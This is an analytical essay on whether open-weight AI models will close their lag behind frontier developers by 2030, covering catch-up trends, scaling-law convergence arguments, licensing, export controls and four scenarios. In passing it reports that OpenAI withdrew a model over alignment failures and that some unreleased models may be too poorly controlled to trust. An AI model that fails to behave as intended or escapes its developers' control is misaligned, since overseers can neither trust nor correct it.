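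OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Some of the increase may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks. The agents are much better at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that serves models to users, and people still provide most of the key ideas. However, some pre-training researchers said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

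*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's compute or 40 per cent of its members. In the formula, losing 30 per cent of compute would add just under two months to the lag. By that measure, agents are valuable but don't yet determine who leads. The survey may understate their long-term value, because a team that works faster for a year also builds better agents for the next year.

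Open developers can use agents too, and an early version of Kimi K3 already did most of Moonshot's work on low-level chip software. Cost limits how much they can use. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. That is at least three times the salary of a junior researcher at DeepSeek. An open-weight model would be cheaper to run, but it would still use some of the limited supply of chips needed for training.

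### Stronger models that the public can't use

Comparisons with public models understate how far ahead the leading developers are. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's review covered three unreleased Anthropic models, which finished training between July and October 2026. In November, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees doubted the strongest could be released safely.

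An open developer trails the leader by roughly the public lag plus the time the leader holds back a finished model, minus the time the open developer holds back its own. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 64 days after a closed model reached the same level. If Anthropic held back that model for 114 days, the delay Cloutier and colleagues assume for Mythos, and Moonshot held back Kimi for 30, Moonshot was about five months behind Anthropic rather than two.

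An unreleased model can also speed up its developer's research while competitors can't learn from it. But some may be less useful than their scores suggest, particularly if their developers can't control them well enough to trust them with research. Open developers also have unreleased models, although nobody outside those companies knows how much better they are than the released ones.

### How open release helps its developers

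Publishing a model can bring its developer money, allies and ideas. The Chinese blog FuneralAI argues, in an essay translated by ChinaTalk, that openness has made Chinese developers more competitive despite their shortage of chips. American companies that deploy Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max pay the developers. When the US government considered restricting such use after K3's release, more than 270 companies and organisations signed a letter supporting open models. FuneralAI doubts that so many would have defended a closed Chinese model. Even so, it considers K3 a full generation behind Claude Fable 5.

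Revenue could reduce r if open developers can use it to buy chips. That revenue needs to grow very fast, because their competitors' spending is rising three- or fourfold a year. Export controls also limit what Chinese companies can buy, even when they have the money.

Sharing methods has a clearer benefit, because DeepSeek and Moonshot can build on each other's published work. Ten developers, each with a tenth of the leader's compute, could in principle run as many experiments as the leader if they didn't duplicate one another's work. But the leader can also read their results and add them to its own private ones. Sharing therefore reduces the disadvantage of being small, but it doesn't give the group knowledge that the leader lacks.

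### When a lasting lag matters less

A permanent lag doesn't always mean a permanent difference in usefulness. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares frontier developers, whose spending grows exponentially, with developers on a fixed budget who benefit only from shared improvements in methods and hardware. It proves that the score gap eventually shrinks to zero on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. On measures without a limit, the gap generally closes only if the score grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

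The same model can look close to the frontier on one kind of measure and far from it on another. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. With r = 10 and a three-month delay in methods, the leader has 13 times as much effective compute, so the open-weight model would make about 1.5 times as many errors.

| Leader's error rate per step | Open-weight model's error rate | Gap on one step | Steps each completes half the time |
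|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 69 and 46 |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.05 points | 693 and 466 |

As both models improve, the gap on a single step almost disappears, while the gap in the length of task they can complete grows tenfold. Customers with short, easily checked tasks would stop noticing the difference, but it would become more noticeable to those who want to delegate the longest possible projects.

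Fogelson and colleagues' result also implies that if harm depends on reaching a fixed level of ability, such as being able to reproduce a software attack, export controls can only delay restricted developers from reaching it as long as shared methods and hardware keep improving. The proof doesn't establish how long this will take, and the gap can widen for years before it closes. Keeping methods secret would lengthen the delay, but restricted developers would still reach that level eventually if some progress were shared.

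## What could happen by 2030

Extending current trends to the end of 2030 puts open-weight models less than three weeks behind the frontier if catch-up times keep halving, but more than two years behind if AI speeds up only the leaders' research. In theory, scores on many tests should converge even if the leaders keep a large advantage in compute, but the gap in the length of tasks that models can complete may keep growing. Every forecast assumes that developers will keep publishing the weights of their strongest models. China has considered limiting such releases, and the US has considered sanctions on the Chinese companies behind them.

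### If catch-up times keep halving

Few people have published dated forecasts about open-weight models. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that these models were 5 to 22 months behind the frontier, depending on the task, and expected the lag to shrink quickly. The lag did shrink, but Dborin's forecast that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026 was wrong.

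The most optimistic trend comes from Cloutier and colleagues, who found that catch-up times fell from about 17 months to 8.5 and then 4.8 over three eras of language models. If later eras last about a year and a half each, the sixth will begin in 2030. If the lag also halves in each later era, it would be about 18 days by the sixth, and open-weight models would in effect have caught up.

Three points are too few to support that forecast, because other curves fit them just as well. For example, the catch-up time could fall towards a minimum above zero, with the excess shrinking by the same proportion in each era. That curve has three adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through all three points.

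| Third catch-up time | Assumed curve | Lag in the sixth era |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months (from Claude Opus 4.5) | halves each time | 0.6 months |
| 4.8 months (from Claude Opus 4.5) | falls towards a minimum of about 2 months | 2.2 months |
| 6 months (from GPT-5.2) | falls towards a minimum of about 5 months | 5.0 months |

Starting the third era with GPT-5.2 instead of Claude Opus 4.5 raises the forecast lag from two months to five. The lag may also have a minimum, since developers who learn of a new method still need a training run to use it. Nobody can know in advance how many eras there will be, because people agree on when an era began only afterwards.

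### If the lag stays the same

The Chinese blog FuneralAI, in the essay that ChinaTalk translated, expects a "protracted war" in which neither side wins quickly. It predicts that relatively small models will eventually handle 90 per cent of tokens, and ever larger and more expensive frontier models the rest. Its main example is Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B, which runs on consumer graphics cards. The blog says this model has reached the level of Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model of six months earlier.

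A steady lag fits the record best, because most estimates since 2023 fall between three and ten months. To keep the lag steady, open developers need to increase their compute about as fast as the leaders do, though they can have less of it. They also need to keep learning from closed models, through distillation or by figuring out how the leaders' methods work.

### If AI speeds up the leaders' research

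The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, changed its forecasts little in August 2026. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, the group forecast that AI would be superhuman at AI research in 2027. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the group gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would at least match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027.

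These forecasts are about the most advanced AI, whoever builds it, but they imply that open-weight models would fall further behind if the leaders keep the benefits to themselves. Suppose open developers are six months behind at the start of 2027, when the leader doubles its pace and theirs stays the same. After four years, they reach the level the leader would have reached in three and a half years at its old pace. The leader reached that level in 21 months, so the lag has grown to 27 months.

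Tadepalli disputes the forecast for 2027. METR measured progress towards automating AI research, which is weak evidence of whether an automated researcher could quickly master other fields, where new data may be slow to collect. Tadepalli also thinks more compute for experiments probably explains part of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, the forecast for AI in general is weaker, but the problem for open developers remains, because they also have less compute for experiments.

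Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google than the forecasts predict, and that the gap is growing. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argue that each new advance in AI costs more than the last, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. Rising costs would help open developers if copying an advance stays cheaper than making it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, by contrast, argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from very weak to extremely strong within a few years.

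In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi takes a middle position, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50 per cent, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Even if the acceleration is real, the lag would reach 27 months only if open-weight developers never achieved the same acceleration. An open-weight model that could do the same research would also speed up its developer's work, as far as the developer's supply of chips allowed. The lag might then stay at several months.

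### Why theory predicts convergence

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) makes the theoretical argument for catching up. It compares a leader whose spending on training grows 3.57-fold a year with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000. For both, better methods raise effective compute 2.8-fold a year, and cheaper hardware raises it another 1.4-fold. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.92-fold a year (2.8 × 1.4), and the leader's grows 14-fold (3.92 × 3.57).

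Loss follows the scaling law

L(C) = 1070 C^(−0.155) + 1.7

where C is effective compute and 1.7 is the error that remains however much compute a developer uses, because text is partly unpredictable. If both start with C₀, the gap in loss after t years is

1070 × [(3.92ᵗ C₀)^(−0.155) − (14ᵗ C₀)^(−0.155)]

Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap eventually disappears. The gap grows at first because the leader's term shrinks faster, and it peaks after about 3.3 years. With C₀ at 10²⁰ FLOP, which is what $1,000 buys in this model, the peak is 0.20. After ten years, the leader spends about $340 million on a training run and the gap is 0.09. After 15 years, the leader spends almost $200 billion and the gap is 0.03.

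Gundlach and colleagues also estimate that an ideal observer would need about 13 tokens of human text at the peak, and about 80 after 15 years, to tell with a 5 per cent chance of error which model predicts the text better.

The leading open developers are in a better position than the meek developer because their budgets grow. Suppose a leader always has ten times as much compute as an open developer, both increase their compute fourfold a year, and methods become three times as efficient each year. The gap in loss between their models would then shrink by about a third each year, to about a fifth of its present size by the end of 2030, but the open-weight models would stay about a year behind.

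The timing of convergence is less certain than whether it happens. With an older estimate of how loss falls with compute, the gap peaks after nine or ten years instead of 3.3. The data are also mixed. By 2025, models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had come close to the best models on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared models by parameter count, the gap seemed constant or growing. They had expected the gap for models with 7 billion parameters to peak around 2027, but the largest observed gap was in 2023 and 2024.

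Their greatest doubt is about reinforcement learning. The argument assumes that all models are approaching the same fixed target, human text. But a model that learns from its own attempts can acquire skills that human text doesn't contain, and its abilities may have no comparable limit. Recent gains have come increasingly from this kind of training, so the argument applies less well to models of 2030 than to those of 2023.

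### Why the answer depends on the measure

Fogelson and colleagues, who include all three people who wrote the earlier paper, reply that convergence depends on what one measures. They compare two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible, while the other wants to delegate the longest possible task at a tolerable error rate. Convergence is certain only for the first goal, because only that goal has an upper limit.

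The growth rates in their appendix can be used to follow both engineers over time. The leader's time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate doubles every seven months. A developer on a fixed budget, who gets only the shared improvements in methods and hardware, follows the same path at 55 per cent of that speed. Both start at the level of GPT-4 in March 2023.

| March of | Leader's time horizon | Fixed-budget developer's time horizon | Leader's success on a four-hour task | Fixed-budget developer's success on a four-hour task |
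|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3.5 hours | 42 minutes | 47% | 18% |
| 2028 | 38 hours | 2.6 hours | 87% | 41% |
| 2030 | 400 hours | 9.6 hours | 98% | 68% |
| 2033 | 14,000 hours | 68 hours | 99.9% | 92% |

The score gap on the four-hour task widens until about 2028, then shrinks to 8 points by 2033. The ratio between the time horizons keeps growing, from 5 in 2026 to about 200 in 2033. The cheaper model could soon be good enough for an engineer who wants four-hour tasks done reliably, but not for one who wants to delegate whole projects.

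These figures are illustrative and don't match either side exactly. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, well above the leader's 3.5 hours here, and the leading open developers do better than a fixed budget would allow. Still, even on a measure that must converge, a developer can be further behind in 2030 than it was in 2026.

Some rewards depend only on rank. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest, a lead of a tenth of a point is worth as much as a lead of twenty points. For other uses, a system only has to be good enough. Even a cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so someone who only wants to beat human players doesn't need the strongest program.

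The leaders' spending also has to keep growing for the gap in compute to last. Fogelson and colleagues point out that this requires revenue to keep up. If customers stop paying much more for better models, the leaders may have to slow their investment, and open developers could catch up in compute as well as in scores.

### Whether developers will keep publishing their best weights

An open developer gives competitors the right to sell its model, so it needs another way to pay for the next one. Moonshot does this partly through its licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which requires large companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement. The licence also requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name, according to Metro Libre. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that allows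 almost any use, as National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes.

Publishing weights attracts users who would otherwise ignore a developer that trails the leaders. If that developer caught up, it would have less reason to publish, because it could earn more by keeping the weights private. Licence fees are unlikely to bring in as much as selling a frontier model that nobody else can offer. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to thezvi's *AI #190*. Moonshot charges a third less for K3.1 Pro than it did for K3.

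Meta published the weights of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, but its October 2026 model, Muse Wonder, is closed. Other American companies have moved towards openness. Amazon released Ergo in December, and Mozilla reports that a major US laboratory returned to open weights in the summer. Thezvi reports that Nvidia is to buy Reflection, an American start-up that develops open-weight models.

Amazon rents out computing and Nvidia sells chips, so both can profit from a model they give away. This makes them less likely than Moonshot to stop publishing models for financial reasons. They also have much better access to chips, although Ergo still trails the best Chinese models.

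Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, argues that open-weight models discourage investment in frontier AI. OpenAI competes with open models, so Ball has an interest in the question. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* replies that he misunderstands how markets create value. If Ball is right, cheap open models would slow progress at the frontier, which would make it easier for them to catch up.

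Developers have also begun to delay or weaken what they publish. The weights of K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 came out about two weeks after the models themselves. Mozilla's September ranking has a separate label for models whose weights have been promised but not released. Short delays hardly affect the lag, but a developer may never release the weights it promised.

Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training. This had only a small effect (81 per cent instead of 90.5 on Moonshot's internal test), and other people can train the published model on security data. But it sets a precedent, and if developers remove more abilities as models become more dangerous, the best open-weight model could fall behind its developer's private version in some fields and match it in others.

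Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* (17 July 2026) makes the clearest dated forecast about the publication of weights. It predicted that China would probably have models with dangerous abilities within six months, and that Chinese companies would then stop publishing their best weights "rather soon". In November, Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, which by the company's own results is about as good at exploiting software flaws as the leading American models of July. Whether that counts as dangerous is debatable, but Chinese companies have so far responded to greater hacking ability by delaying releases and removing data, and they still publish their best weights.

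### What governments might do

US officials have considered restricting Chinese open-weight models at least twice. In summer 2025, the Commerce Department circulated draft rules against them, but officials who feared harm to innovation blocked the plan, according to Global Times' *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, which cites Axios. The debate continued because use of the Chinese models grew abroad, as Feng (2026) reports in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*.

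Kimi K3 revived the debate in July 2026. A White House official accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips to build the model, which Nvidia's head disputed (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Officials also discussed a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers.

The administration dropped these ideas for now after protests from the technology industry, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions, while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worked against them. Each side had a commercial interest. A source quoted by Global Times expects slower measures instead, such as rules on what the government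 may buy and pressure on companies that use Chinese models.

Such measures would affect who uses open-weight models more than how good they are. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls on published weights can work only at certain points. A ban on hosting would still hurt Moonshot by cutting off fees from American companies, leaving less money for its next model.

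Governments can control closed models much more easily than open-weight ones. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, and Fable didn't return until 1 July. Episodes like this give foreign customers a reason to prefer models whose weights they can download and keep.

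Other proposals would leave open weights legal. Transformer describes an American plan that would make it easier to release US models no more capable than the best Chinese open-weight ones. American open developers could then match Chinese models quickly but would find it harder to pass them. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes bans but recommends that open developers reduce foreseeable risks before release. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model further only as they show that doing so is safe. Requirements like these could extend a two-week delay to several months.

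China's choices matter more, since most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. President Xi Jinping reaffirmed the country's support for open-source AI in July 2026. But earlier that month, Reuters reported that China was considering restrictions on advanced models, which could include limits on publishing weights. If China banned publishing weights, the best remaining open-weight models would immediately be those from American companies, such as Ergo.

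Withholding weights does not clearly improve security. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a case where skilled attackers take an average of 1.05 years to find a substitute for a withheld model, and defenders take 1.43 years. After one year, an attacker has a 61 per cent chance of having a substitute and a defender 50 per cent, so withholding delays defenders more. But it also keeps the model from less skilled attackers. Commey assumed these rates, and each of the four release policies in the model is best under some assumptions. Governments with the same goals could therefore disagree about which policy to choose.

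### If closed developers slow down

In June 2026, Anthropic called for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier development, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. OpenAI later withdrew what would have been GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures, meaning it did not reliably behave as intended, as thezvi reports in *AI #188*.

If the leaders halved their pace and open developers kept theirs, a six-month lag would close in a year. If the leaders stopped completely, it would close in six months. Both figures are probably too low, because open developers would have fewer new methods to copy and no stronger models to distil. If the leaders kept developing models but stopped releasing them, open-weight models would catch up only with the best models already released.

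The effect of any limit would also depend on its form. According to thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI has proposed pacing development by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Such a limit would do little to slow improvements from post-training, which produced most of the gain from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro. If developers everywhere accepted the same limit, open-weight models could reach it a few months after closed ones and stay level with them. But a government worried enough to impose a limit might not allow the weights of a model that had reached it to be published.

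### Four scenarios for 2030

Open-weight models could catch up by 2030 if the leaders slow down, or if open developers get much more compute and methods keep spreading quickly. A steady lag of three to eight months would require the least change from today. The lag could exceed a year if AI-driven research mainly helps the companies that already lead. In a fourth scenario, developers such as Moonshot stay close to the frontier but stop publishing their best weights.

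Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, provides an early check on whether open-weight models are catching up. If their lag behind frontier models stays steady, an open-weight model would match Fable 5.2 on private tests between February and July 2027. The comparison requires both models to take the same version of each test.

| Scenario | Observations in 2027 that would support it | Observations in 2028 that would support it |
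|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models draw level | One matches Fable 5.2 on private tests by the end of January, or closed developers agree to a long pause | Open-weight models match several new closed models in a row within weeks, including on long tasks |
| The lag stays at three to eight months | One matches Fable 5.2 on private tests between February and July | Lags on private tests are still three to eight months, and closed models still earn most of the revenue |
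| The lag grows to more than a year | No open developer matches Fable 5.2 by December, even with a model it keeps private | Evaluators find that the leaders have sped up further, and the best open-weight model is more than 18 months behind |
| The strongest weights stay private | Moonshot or Z.ai sells a new flagship for over three months without publishing it, or China limits releases | The best downloadable model is at least six months behind what the same developers sell as a service |

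The best way to tell the last two scenarios apart is to compare open developers' hosted models with their published ones. If Moonshot's hosted models keep up with Anthropic's but its published ones don't, Moonshot has chosen not to release its best models. If its hosted models fall behind too, the frontier developers have widened their lead.
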